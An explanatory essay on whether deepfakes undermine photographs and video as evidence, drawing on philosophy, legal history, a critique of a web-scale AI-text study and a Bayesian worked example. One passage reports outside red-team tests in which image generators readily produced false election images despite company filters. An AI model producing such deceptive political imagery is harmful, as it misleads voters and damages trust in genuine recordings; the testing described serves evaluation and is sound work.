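# Deepfake images and video and the value of photographs as evidence

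## What is claimed about synthetic pictures and synthetic text

Photographs and videos have long counted as stronger evidence than written or spoken reports. A camera had to be at the scene to make them, and a convincing forgery took skill and time. Generative AI models, which produce new text, pictures or sound after training on large collections of existing material, have made such forgery quick and easy. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) claims, roughly, that synthetic pictures threaten truth more directly than synthetic text does, because people have trusted photographs as records of what happened. The claim sounds plausible, but testing it requires careful wording because people use "deepfake" for several different things.

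A *synthetic image or video* is one that a generative AI model made, wholly or in substantial part. Many are harmless and obviously not genuine recordings, such as a picture of a cartoon dragon. A *deepfake* is a synthetic or AI-altered image or video that shows people, places or events realistically enough to pass for a genuine recording. The alteration can be as small as one new face in an otherwise authentic video. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone, so a realistic parody clip counts too. Much deepfake material is sexual abuse imagery, which seriously harms the person shown whether or not anybody believes it is real.

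A *miscaptioned picture* is a genuine picture that someone presents with a false account of what it shows or when or where it was taken, such as a photograph of an old flood posted as today's. Software that looks for traces of AI won't catch it, because the picture has none. People misled each other this way long before AI image generators existed, so deepfakes should be blamed only for the harm they add.

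### How a generator makes a realistic picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, in amounts varying up to pure static. A neural network receives each noisy picture with its caption and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and a user's prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts some of it, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times, until a clean picture remains. The prompt influences every step because the program converts it into numbers that the network processes alongside the picture. Many systems work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it into pixels at the end, which saves a lot of computation. Other generators predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts the next word.

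The program does not need a photograph of the scene it depicts. The network has learned patterns from its training pictures, such as how shadows fall and how a phone camera blurs a moving hand, and it reproduces them whether or not the scene ever took place. The program can also feed the network a source photograph alongside the prompt, so that the result keeps a particular face, room or street. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) lists more natural lighting and better preservation of the subjects in reference photos among that model's improvements. Video generators commonly remove noise from a whole block of frames together, which helps keep a face or a jacket the same from one frame to the next.

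By late 2026, generating video costs very little. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash generates and edits 15-second clips at a price 30% lower than before (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) gives the price as $0.07 per second of 720p video, or about $1.05 for a full clip. People without a subscription could try some of the new features for free (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). Chinese companies offer longer clips and lower prices. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*, a trade article from October 2026, describes 30-second 4K clips from the model Kling 4.0. It also gives a starting price of 0.09 yuan per second, a little over one US cent, for Vidu Q4 Preview, which accepts 15 reference images.

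According to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), sound is now standard in AI-generated video clips, and at least one model with open weights ranks in the top three when people compare outputs blind. Open weights make misuse easier because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the filters that a company puts around its own service.

Still images are even quicker to make. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools produce 4 billion images a week, and that one image can take as little as six seconds at the low-quality setting. The total includes all kinds of images, such as logos and cartoons, so it doesn't show how many deepfakes are made.

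Companies try to block the worst uses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), a safety document, acknowledges that the model's added realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing political or sexual deepfakes of real people, places or events. OpenAI tested its filters with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 generated images broke the company's policies, and the filters caught all but 27 of those.

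Outside testers looking at election material have been much less impressed. *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in October that OpenAI's new generator made images carrying false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases. OpenAI's own result measured something different, breaches of its policies across every category, including violence and sexual content. Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, repeated disinformation tests from the spring on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Someone who wants a false political picture in late 2026 can probably get one from a large company's product or from an open model.

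### A web-scale test of AI text

None of this shows that synthetic pictures do more damage than synthetic text. That comparison requires knowing what synthetic text has done, which Dolezal and colleagues tried to find out. They drew 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025 from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month and took at most one from any host. From each page they kept the longest paragraph, dropping pages where it had fewer than 100 words or was not in English. They then ran Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector they had chosen after comparing four such programs.

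By mid-2025 the program classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. (A later study of a different set of pages, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), put the share at about 24% of crawlable pages in August 2026.)

Dolezal and colleagues used this monthly series to test six common suspicions about what AI text does to the web. For each, they measured a property of every monthly sample and correlated it with the AI share. The correlation coefficient, rho, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The results supported two of the suspicions. In months with more AI text, pages were more similar in meaning (rho = 0.47) and more of them had a positive tone (rho = 0.56). The researchers found no statistically significant relation in the other four tests, including the test of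 what they call truth decay.

GPT-4o-mini, a language model, read up to 6,000 characters of each page's text and extracted at most five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid study participants, then checked the claims against established sources. Each person took five articles, and about a fifth of the assignments overlapped so that the researchers could measure how well the checkers agreed. Checkers could mark a claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or facing conflicting evidence. The researchers then correlated the share of refuted claims in each month with that month's AI share. The two did not rise together, which they should have done if AI text were filling the web with falsehoods. The correlation (rho) was −0.19, with a p-value of 0.27, which means that chance alone would often produce a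 correlation of this size even if the two were unrelated.

The study fact-checked far fewer articles than it sampled, so its size is not a good reason to read this finding as good news about AI text. Fifty people checking five articles each could make at most 250 checks. Spread evenly over 33 months, that is between seven and eight articles and no more than about 38 claims a month.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of the claims on human-written pages are false, and 20% of those on AI-written pages. As the AI share of new sites climbs steadily from zero to 35%, the overall rate of false claims rises from 10% to 13.5%. That is a serious deterioration of the web, but the rise of 3.5 percentage points is smaller than the chance error in a rate estimated from 38 claims, which is typically about five points. Under these assumptions, the expected correlation is just under 0.2, while a correlation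 across 33 monthly points has to reach about 0.34 to pass the usual threshold of significance. The test would therefore miss a doubling of the error rate roughly four times out of five.

The real situation is probably somewhat worse than in this example, because claims from one article tend to be right or wrong together and the overlapping assignments reduce the number of separate articles. The negative sign of the result is weak evidence against an effect as large as a doubling and very weak evidence against a smaller one.

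Other features of the design also make the result harder to interpret. The checkers spent 41 minutes on average, which is under two minutes per claim if every article yielded five claims. The paper reports no score for agreement between checkers, and careless verdicts would tend to hide a real relation. The measure also counts only refuted claims as errors. Language models are known for inventing details about obscure people or products. There may be no source that contradicts such a detail, so a careful checker would mark it "not enough evidence".

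Comparing whole months is an indirect method, since much else on the web changed between 2022 and 2025. A more direct test would compare the error rates of AI and human pages from the same months. Dolezal and colleagues compared AI and human pages for similarity of meaning, where AI pages scored 33% higher, but they report no such comparison for factual errors. They also surveyed US adults about each suspicion, but the percentages they print for the truth-decay question add up to 110, so those figures are unreliable.

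The result does not support the idea that AI text has made the web less accurate, but it is too weak to rule this out.

### The remark about images

At the end of their discussion, Dolezal and colleagues write that AI text mainly narrows the range of meanings online. They think deepfakes endanger pictures as evidence more directly, and may cause a "more visceral" kind of truth decay across society, because people have historically trusted photographs. Their claim about deepfakes is a conjecture, since they collected no images and measured no reactions to them. They say early in the paper that they leave everything except text for future work, and they call for studies of pictures and video on the same scale.

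The conjecture also has a weakness on the text side. It contrasts dangerous pictures with text whose main effect is sameness, and that description of text relies on the null result above. If AI text has been adding falsehoods at a rate too low for 250 article checks to detect, the difference in danger between pictures and text may be smaller than the remark implies. On the picture side, "visceral" needs to be defined before anyone can test the claim. A reasonable reading is that seeing something produces a belief, feeling or memory that arises before reflection or survives it. Experiments can test for this by showing people the same false story as a picture and as text.

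The term "truth decay" is also confusing because it had a much wider meaning before this study used it. In *Truth Decay*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Kavanagh and Rich (2018) defined it as four linked trends in American public life: growing disagreement about facts and how to interpret data, a blurring of the line between opinion and fact, an increase in the volume and influence of opinion and personal experience relative to fact, and falling trust in formerly respected sources of information. The causes they proposed were cognitive bias, changes in the information system such as social media, an education system with too little time for critical thinking, and polarization. They also looked for the same trends in the 1890s, 1920s and 1960s. They found that opinion had crowded out fact before, but saw no sign in those periods of growing disagreement about facts themselves.

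The share of refuted claims on new web pages measures none of these four trends. People could come to trust nothing they read even if the error rate stayed constant. They could also go on relying on good sources while errors multiply on pages that nobody visits. For photographs, it is more useful to define truth decay much as RAND does, as a decline in how far people can, and do, use evidence to settle factual questions. RAND's report appeared in January 2018, years before anyone could order a realistic video for a dollar, so a decline of this kind plainly has other causes, and the effect of deepfakes would add to them.

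Deepfakes could cause harm in two ways. The first is false belief, in which people take a picture of something that never happened as a record of a real event. How much harm follows depends on how often people see such pictures, how well they can tell them from authentic ones, and whether a picture persuades more than the same falsehood in writing. The second is false doubt, in which people dismiss a genuine recording, either because they have grown suspicious of recordings in general or because somebody with something to hide has called it a fake. The benefit to that person is called the liar's dividend. Dolezal and colleagues suspect that synthetic text may similarly lead readers to discount everything online, though they did not test this.

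People may doubt genuine pictures even when there are very few deepfakes, and perhaps none of the event in question, so long as they know that convincing ones are possible. This damage could therefore be considerable even if a count of synthetic pictures on the web were low. Remedies can also conflict, since warning people about false pictures may make them warier of true ones too.

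## Why photographs came to be trusted as evidence

How much deepfakes can weaken photographs as evidence depends on why people trusted photographs. They did so partly because light from the scene makes the picture, whatever the photographer believes about it. Good fakes also used to take skill and time, so people rarely saw one. In addition, editors, courts and ordinary people got into the habit of checking each other's stories against recordings, and they punished those they caught faking recordings. Much of the disagreement about how bad deepfakes will be is about which of these reasons mattered most.

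### The causal link

Someone who hallucinates a unicorn can paint it, but a photograph would show whatever was really there, perhaps a horse. The railway magnate Leland Stanford relied on this difference in the 1870s, when he wanted to settle whether a galloping horse ever has all four hooves in the air. He went to a photographer, Eadweard Muybridge, because a sketch artist could only have drawn what he thought horses did.

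The philosopher Kendall Walton (1984) went much further in *Transparent Pictures*, arguing that photographs are "transparent", meaning that people see through them to the things photographed. In his view, someone looking at an old snapshot of her great-grandmother literally sees her great-grandmother. Photographs let people see the past, much as telescopes let them see distant things and microscopes tiny ones.

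Cohen and Meskin (2004), in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, reject this conclusion but set out the reasons for it clearly. A photograph depends on the scene regardless of what the photographer notices. If the great-grandmother had been smiling, the picture would have been different. A good portrait painter would have painted the smile too, but only if he noticed it and chose to include it. People also make similar mistakes when looking at photographs and when looking at things directly. A viewer may mistake a barn for a house because they look alike, while a reader of a smudged description is more likely to mistake the word "barn" for "bar".

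Walton's argument helps explain why photographs make good evidence, though that was not his main subject. Photographs record things that the photographer never noticed or cared about, such as the stray chickens and dirty dishes in Walton's examples. They also keep their value as evidence when the photographer does not vouch for them. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, quotes the philosopher Richard Moran on this point. Moran argues that a picture of events in a park is just as informative after we learn that the photographer does not offer it as a true record. We lose our reason to believe a witness's story, however, if she tells us that she does not offer it as true.

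Few philosophers accept that people literally see the dead in photographs, but it is hard to explain why a mirror lets people see things and a photograph does not. Earlier critics suggested that seeing an object requires a rough idea of where it is. Walton replied that someone who looks at a carnation through a long chain of mirrors surely sees it, even though she has no idea where it is. Cohen and Meskin therefore drop any requirement about what the viewer believes and look instead at what information the process carries.

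Cohen and Meskin use "information" in a technical sense. A working thermometer carries information about a room because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F if the thermometer reads 72°F than if it doesn't, and because the reading would change if the temperature did. This holds whether or not anyone trusts the thermometer. A mirror carries information about where a flower is, since moving the flower changes the image. If a viewer carries a photograph of the flower across the room, the flower's position relative to her changes but the picture stays the same, so the photograph carries information about what the flower looked like but not about where it is. Cohen and Meskin call such a source a "spatially agnostic informant", and they argue that seeing an object requires a process that carries information about where it is.

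They think this apparent defect is a large part of what makes photographs useful. Eyes and mirrors give accurate visual information only to people in the right place at the right time. A juror can study a photograph of a kitchen she has never visited, years after the owner rebuilt it.

An accurate portrait can do the same, but people do not treat portraits as evidence in the way they treat photographs. Cohen and Meskin argue that this is because viewers judge a picture by its type. Viewers believe that photographs generally record how things looked and that portraits may flatter, so they trust a portrait less even when it is accurate. Illustrations in bird guides are an exception, because birdwatchers know this type of picture and rely on it even though it is drawn by hand. The special standing of photographs therefore depends partly on people's beliefs about them, which could have been different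 if history had been different.

This habit of classifying also makes deepfakes effective. Viewers take a deepfake for a photograph because it looks like one, so they wrongly assume that a real scene in front of a camera determined what it shows. A deepfake of a minister accepting a bribe could look exactly the same even if he had refused it.

The causal link in a genuine photograph guarantees less than people tend to think. It connects the picture to whatever was in front of the lens, but that may have been an actor, and the picture alone may not show when or where it was taken. A miscaptioned picture still has this link. Warburton, in *The photographs worth far more than a thousand words*, describes photographs as traces that picture some of their causes, and points out that identifying those causes takes background knowledge. His example is the 2001 photograph of Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor,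 the former Prince Andrew, with Virginia Giuffre. Mountbatten-Windsor hinted that someone had manipulated it. Warburton thinks that evidence from the Epstein files seems to support Giuffre's account of the time and place. Without such background knowledge or a detailed forensic analysis, he says, a snapshot is circumstantial evidence at best.

### The cost of forgery

The causal link also helps only if nobody has altered the picture, and for most of the history of photography, convincing alterations were hard to make. Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, gives the example of Stalin's retouchers, who used scalpels and airbrushes to remove disgraced comrades from photographs. A 1926 picture showed Stalin with three other men, who disappeared over successive versions until he stood alone in an image that was more painting than photograph. Film was even harder to fake,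 and Hollywood studios needed a great deal of money, time and talent to make convincing footage of things that never happened.

The time needed to fake a video mattered as much as the money. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that more than 100 people were present and no camera or reporter had captured the incident. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. Rini points out that the videos settled the matter because nobody believed a forger could produce two matching videos overnight.

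Some philosophers compare fake photographs to mimicry in animals. The bright bands of a coral snake warn that it is venomous, and some harmless snakes have similar bands. The warning works as long as the mimics are not too common. Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga, whose argument Cavedon-Taylor summarizes, think photographs are reliable for similar reasons, because fakes cost a lot to make, people punish the harmful ones, and most people benefit if photographs stay informative. They also think faking limits itself, since people would ignore pictures if fakes became too common, and there would then be no point in making more. Don Fallis uses the same snakes to argue that every increase in fakes lowers the amount of information a genuine video carries.

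That last argument is not very reassuring, because by the time faking pictures is no longer worthwhile, genuine ones no longer persuade anyone either. A forger who wants to be believed would then lose interest, but one who only wants to spread doubt would have succeeded.

The difficulty of forgery cannot be the whole explanation either, because some fakes were always easy to make. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, published photographs of fairies taken by two girls in West Yorkshire. Kodak's technicians refused to certify them, though they agreed that the materials showed no signs of faking. About sixty years later, the women admitted that they had drawn the fairies on cardboard and posed them for the camera, so the negatives contained no alterations to find. People continued to trust photographs after this, so something besides the difficulty of forgery must have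 protected that trust.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini argues that recordings matter most for their effect on ordinary talk. People learn most of what they know from what others tell them. This is reasonable because speakers are expected to be sincere and to know what they are talking about, and those who regularly fail get a reputation as liars or idiots. Recordings strengthen these norms from outside, a role she calls the *epistemic backstop* ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge"). It works in two ways.

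One use of recordings is *acute correction*, in which a recording shows that somebody's account was false. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the cover-up of the Watergate burglary, and his aides repeated the denial in public. But he had secretly taped conversations in his office, and when he finally handed over a tape from June 1972, people could hear him ordering that the CIA interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. The tape had only sound, but the argument also applies to video.

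A recording can also help resolve disagreements between honest witnesses. Thousands of people were present when an assassin shot John F. Kennedy in 1963, and they disagreed about where the shots came from. A home movie by Abraham Zapruder, a bystander, gave investigators an independent record to compare with the testimony. But according to the journalist Max Holland, the first shot came before Zapruder started filming. Investigators who tried to fit all three shots into the film produced inconsistencies, which conspiracy theorists seized on.

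The other way is *passive regulation*, in which people speak more carefully because a recording might exist. Rini thinks this matters more than acute correction, since it works all the time and doesn't require an actual recording. Her main example comes from May 2017, when Trump fired the FBI's director, James Comey. Comey alleged that this was retaliation for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump tweeted that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations, and admitted a month later that he had none. Many observers thought the threat made Comey more credible, because someone who knows that the president may have taped him has a strong reason to tell the truth.

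The evidence for acute correction is good, because in cases like Nixon's we can see opinion change when a tape is released. The evidence for passive regulation is thin. Rini only suspects that people mislead each other much less than they did before recordings became widespread, and she cites no measurement. Nixon lied even about conversations that his own machine was recording. Rini also limits the claim to public events, since most people do not expect to be recorded at home. If passive regulation is weak, losing it would do less harm than she fears.

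Her argument also requires recordings to be more than another person's word. She draws on Cavedon-Taylor, who holds that photographs can give us knowledge the way looking does, while paintings can only give us knowledge the way being told does. Her example is a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that she saw in Berlin. It clashed with her memory of the place, but she could not say how. A photograph immediately showed that the painter had moved the temple to improve the composition. If photographs were only as reliable as the photographer's honesty, this one would have been a third opinion and could not have settled the question.

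### Photographs in court

Courts were slower to grant photographs this independence. American judges were already split in the 1880s. *Photographs furnish evidence*, by the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, quotes a Georgia judgment, *Franklin v. State* (1882): "We cannot conceive of a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". The picture showed a murder victim's slashed throat. The victim had already been buried, according to an article in the magazine Cabinet, so the jury could not inspect the wound. The chief justice, James Jackson, thought the photograph would be more accurate than anyone's memory.

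Other judges classed photographs with maps and sketches, as aids that helped a jury follow a witness's testimony. In one case about an injury on a badly kept road, the court treated photographs and pictures made by hand the same way. Either was admissible if someone proved that it was a true representation.

This cautious view shaped the rule that Mnookin describes in *Photographic Evidence*, which requires someone familiar with what the photograph depicts to testify that it is accurate. The witness can be the photographer or anyone else who knows the scene. Lawyers call this approach *pictorial testimony* because, in theory, the photograph only illustrates what the witness swears to. *Ocular Proof*, a history of photographs as legal evidence in Canada, Britain and the United States, also describes judges who praised the accuracy of photographs but still required a knowledgeable witness.

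There was a good reason to require a witness to vouch for a photograph. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what they assert, largely because the other side cannot question the person who made them. The other side cannot cross-examine a photograph either, so the requirement gave them a witness to question.

Automatic cameras made this arrangement unworkable because they could photograph events that no witness had seen, leaving nobody to swear that the pictures were accurate. X-rays had raised the same problem decades earlier, since no witness had seen the bone. In the second half of the twentieth century, US courts increasingly accepted a *silent witness* theory, under which a recording can count as evidence in its own right if someone shows that the process behind it was reliable. In *United States v. Taylor*, a federal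 case from 1976, robbers had locked the staff of a bank in the vault while a camera went on taking pictures. Prosecutors called people who explained how the camera worked, who had handled the film and how it was developed, and the appeals court accepted this as sufficient.

Under pictorial testimony, the court relies on a person's word, and under the silent witness theory, it relies on a process and the people who maintain it. A picture of unknown origin proves nothing under either theory. Courts have therefore worked for well over a century in something close to the situation that Rini fears, in which a recording is only as trustworthy as whoever vouches for it. Outside court, though, people look at pictures without these checks.

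### Faked photographs before AI

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote argues fears about deepfakes rest on a false idea of the past. Faking is about as old as photography. Early negatives could not capture land and sky properly in one exposure, so photographers combined two, and many used the same sky repeatedly. By the 1850s exhibitors were showing retouched prints, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep such prints out of exhibitions.

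These early changes were mostly cosmetic, but some were frauds. William Mumler used multiple exposures to make and sell "spirit photographs" in which a ghost appeared beside the sitter. After his trial in 1869, the New York *World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It worried that forgers would use the trick to ruin reputations and confuse future historians. People made much the same predictions about digital retouching in the 1980s and later about deepfakes.

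Political fakes followed soon afterwards. In 1871, after the French government crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary city government, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced a series on the Commune's crimes. He photographed the streets, photographed actors in suitable poses, replaced their heads with those of real communards, and finished the pictures with paint. The pictures carried dates and lists of names, and they sold widely as prints and postcards. In the 1930s a historian still took them for real photographs of staged events. Some early film was also faked, including footage of naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898 that shows toy boats.

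Newspapers were among the worst offenders in faking photographs. Until the 1880s they could not easily print photographs, so artists copied them by hand and often embellished them. When half-tone printing made it possible to reproduce the photographs themselves, printers kept embellishing them. An editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that everybody faked. As late as the 1920s the New York *Evening Graphic* was illustrating scandals with "composographs", collages of staged scenes and real people's faces. Many showed women in sexualized poses, and the paper earned the nickname "the porno-graphic".

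Habgood-Coote concludes that the camera alone never made photographs trustworthy. He draws on the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's account of instruments. Someone who reads a kitchen scale relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Similarly, someone who looks at a press photograph relies on a practice of taking, editing and publishing pictures. That practice can go wrong even when nobody lies. Until the 1980s, manufacturers set up film and its processing to render white skin accurately, and photographs often obscured the faces of people with dark skin in artificial shadow.

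On this view, people can trust photographs when the practice has good norms and its members enforce them. The historian Andie Tucher, on whom Habgood-Coote relies, describes how American press photographers developed such norms. In the 1880s reporters openly invented details to add colour, and "fake" was a neutral word for doing so. By the late 1890s they had begun to define themselves by their commitment to facts, and "faker" had become an insult. Newspaper photographers then went through the same change, presenting themselves as committed to the truth and condemning colleagues who manipulated their pictures. By the 1930s manipulation in the press had become much rarer.

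Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a blog post with the same argument, treats this episode as a test of Rini's prediction. American newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s were full of altered photographs. If she is right, readers should have stopped trusting newspaper photographs in general and started judging each one by its maker's honesty. Instead, according to the post, photographers argued about faking and then created the profession of photojournalism.

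This is a good argument against a sudden collapse, but the evidence is about photographers, not their readers. Nobody polled newspaper readers in 1895, and they may well have distrusted the pictures. The photographers' wish to distance themselves from "fakers" suggests that somebody did. The repair was also slow, taking about half a century from 1884, when the engraver Stephen Horgan complained that newspapers altered practically every photograph, to the end of the composographs.

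### What should happen when forgery is cheap

Rini had anticipated this kind of objection, that if Photoshop did not destroy trust in evidence, deepfakes should not either. She answers partly that earlier methods could not produce convincing video overnight, or flood the public with conflicting videos of the same event. She also thinks moving pictures feel more like reality than stills, so losing faith in them would be more disturbing. The reply she considers perhaps the most important is that video had been protecting trust in still photographs all along. In 2019 a photograph circulated that seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally. The natural response was to look for a video, and there was one, which showed something only slightly less strange. She suggests that Photoshop may already have reduced still photographs to mere testimony without many people noticing, because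 they could still check photographs against video.

This explains the Photoshop years quite well, but not the 1880s and 1890s, when newspaper readers had little or no film to check the pictures against. Norms seem to have been the main reason people trusted photographs then, which supports Habgood-Coote's argument. But he also argued in 2023 that deepfakes were mostly "janky" and took large image collections, computing power and skill to make. That is no longer true now that a realistic 15-second clip costs about a dollar. His argument about norms can stand without that claim, but video is now a less useful check on stills because it is no longer expensive to fake.

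The accounts lead to different expectations. If a photograph's value as evidence comes from its causal link to the scene, genuine photographs are as good a trace as they ever were, but viewers can no longer tell which photographs are genuine. Cohen and Meskin's account implies that viewers will then revise their beliefs about the whole class of photographs. They might still trust a narrower class that they can recognize, such as pictures from a particular news agency, just as birdwatchers trust one kind of drawing. If photographs were reliable mainly because forgery was expensive, their reliability should fall as forgery gets cheaper, and fastest where a fake is worth most to its maker.

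Rini expects a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which nobody can establish whether an important recording is real. Recordings would gradually become one more form of testimony, which people accept or reject along party lines. Speakers would grow careless once they could dismiss any recording as fake. She doubts that people could simply return to the habits of the early nineteenth century, because nobody alive has practised them and news now travels much faster.

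Habgood-Coote expects video to become weaker evidence in proportion to how often people break the norms. Misleading edits and false captions had already made video imperfectly reliable, and deepfakes make it somewhat less reliable. He also questions whether society needs an independent check on testimony, since people can compare several witnesses' accounts. He proposes repeating what the press photographers did and making "deepfake" an accusation that people want to avoid.

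Whether norms against faking photographs can work depends on who is doing the faking. A forger weighs the gain against the cost of making the fake plus the expected penalty. Suppose a fake is worth $1,000 to a press photographer, who has a one-in-ten chance of losing a career worth $100,000. The expected penalty is $10,000, so he should not do it even if the fake costs nothing to make. Someone with a throwaway account has no career to lose. If the law is also unlikely to reach him, the main deterrent was the expense of forgery, which has largely disappeared. The norms of the 1900s worked on a fairly small profession that controlled what newspapers printed, and they would have much less influence on everyone with a phone.

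Looking at where trust falls should help distinguish the two views. If Rini is right, people will come to doubt even footage from careful newsrooms, and public figures will deny genuine recordings more often and get away with it. If Habgood-Coote is right, people will become warier of anonymous clips but keep relying on outlets that punish faking. The second outcome is clearly better, but it would still harm people who have no institution to vouch for them. Rini notes that smartphone videos of police brutality have let Black Americans confront a public that did not believe them. Those videos were persuasive because viewers did not need to know or trust the person filming.

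## How cheap forgery changes what a picture proves

When anyone can fake a video for a dollar, genuine videos prove less than they used to, even though nothing in them has changed. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis explains why, using fellow philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of how signals carry information.

On this account, a video of a mayor taking a bribe carries the information that she took one if such a video is more likely to turn up when she did than when she didn't. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely it is, and the higher the ratio, the more information the video carries. At a ratio of 1, the video is equally likely either way, so viewers learn nothing from it about whether she took a bribe. Deepfakes make such a video more likely to turn up when the mayor is innocent, so they lower the ratio for every video of this kind,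 including the real ones.

The ratio also depends on the viewer, since a fake lowers it only for the people it convinces. Keith Raymond Harris points out in *Real Fakes* (2022) that a harmless snake with a coral snake's stripes may mislead a novice but not a snake expert. Similarly, a fake that a forensic analyst spots immediately does not reduce how much she can learn from genuine videos.

### A worked example

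Some invented numbers show how large the loss can be. Suppose that 10% of rumours about mayors taking bribes are true, and that a convincing picture comes out in half of the true cases. Half is a generous estimate, since people don't usually take bribes on camera. Out of 1,000 rumours, 100 are true, and 50 of those produce a genuine picture. If forgers make a convincing fake for one in a thousand of the 900 false rumours, about one of the roughly 51 pictures will be fake. Anyone who sees such a picture should be about 98% sure that the mayor is guilty.

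| Chance of a convincing fake if there was no bribe | Fakes for every 50 genuine pictures | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 1 | 500 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 10 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 225 | 2 | 18% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 500 turns this into 500 to 9, or about 98%, while a ratio of 10 gives 10 to 9, or about 53%.

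Much of the damage happens while fakes are still fairly unusual. In the middle row, forgers fake a picture for only one false rumour in 20, yet a picture that used to settle the matter now leaves the probability that the rumour is true close to one half. More cameras could not make up for this. Even if every real bribe produced a picture, the probability of a picture when the rumour is true would only double, from 0.5 to 1, while the probability when it is false has risen fiftyfold.

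The top row may, however, overstate how strong pictures were as evidence before deepfakes. Actors, misleading edits and false captions can also produce a convincing picture of something that didn't happen. If they already did so in 1% of false cases, the ratio was only 50 even then, and a picture would have raised belief to 85% instead of 98%. That rate probably varies a lot with the subject. Plenty of old flood photographs can be passed off as today's flood, so deepfakes add little to that problem. They add more when the claim is that a particular mayor accepted an envelope of cash, because there is usually no old photograph of that to miscaption.

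### The same accusation in writing

Suppose a named resident writes that she saw the mayor take the money, and that residents make such reports in 50% of true cases and 5% of false ones. The ratio is 10, so a reader should be 53% sure. Before cheap forgery, one picture with a ratio of 500 was almost as strong evidence as three independent reports of this kind, which together have a ratio of 1,000.

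Image generators do not change the value of a written accusation as evidence, because writing a false one never took any skill. Such accusations were informative because most people do not want to accuse an innocent person, or fear being found out. Pictures can lose much more of their value, since they were stronger evidence than accusations largely because they were hard to forge.

This comparison favours text only if others can identify the resident as a real person. Harris counts social bots and people posting under invented identities as online fakes, along with deepfakes. A program that can pose as fifty residents also lowers the value of an anonymous written report as evidence.

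The picture still has some value as evidence. If there is a fake in 5% of false cases, the picture is worth exactly as much as the resident's report. If there is a fake in 25% of them, it is worth less, but that figure assumes the picture's source is unknown. If the resident says that she took the picture herself, it is normally worth at least as much as her word. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), Fallis similarly predicted that once deepfakes are cheap and easy, videos and photographs will have no more value as evidence than a drawing. A drawing can still be useful evidence. If a careful witness sketches the car that hit a cyclist, the police should look at the sketch and trust it about as much as they trust her. Rini thinks even this loss of value would be serious, because recordings could no longer act as an independent check on what people say.

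### Who would bother to fake it

Calculating how far to trust a picture requires an estimate of the chance that someone would fake that particular event and get the fake in front of viewers. The share of all images that are synthetic can be a very misleading substitute for that estimate. Billions of synthetic logos and cartoons would not make a picture of the mayor any less credible. But even if only one image in a million were synthetic, fakes could still be a serious problem for a candidate whose opponents want a scandal three days before an election.

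Harris reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three views of when fakes threaten knowledge. Harris prefers the view that the threat comes from the *propensity* for convincing and relevant fakes to appear. This depends on people's motives and abilities, and on how well others remove fakes. A second view is that the threat depends on how many relevant fakes exist. But suppose a politician's opponents are about to make a deepfake of him using a slur, then drop the plan because a genuine video of him doing so comes out. No fake exists, yet viewers could easily have believed one. A third view is that fakes threaten knowledge whenever people are able to make them. But people are always able to lie, and we still learn from what they tell us.

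A video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude because people have more motive to fake the slur, though both are equally easy to make. Harris compares this to a used-car lot, where people have good reason to doubt what the salesman says about the cars but not everything else they hear that day. The same picture can also deserve more trust in one setting than in another. A photograph of a dented bumper is good evidence in a family chat but weaker evidence in an insurance claim.

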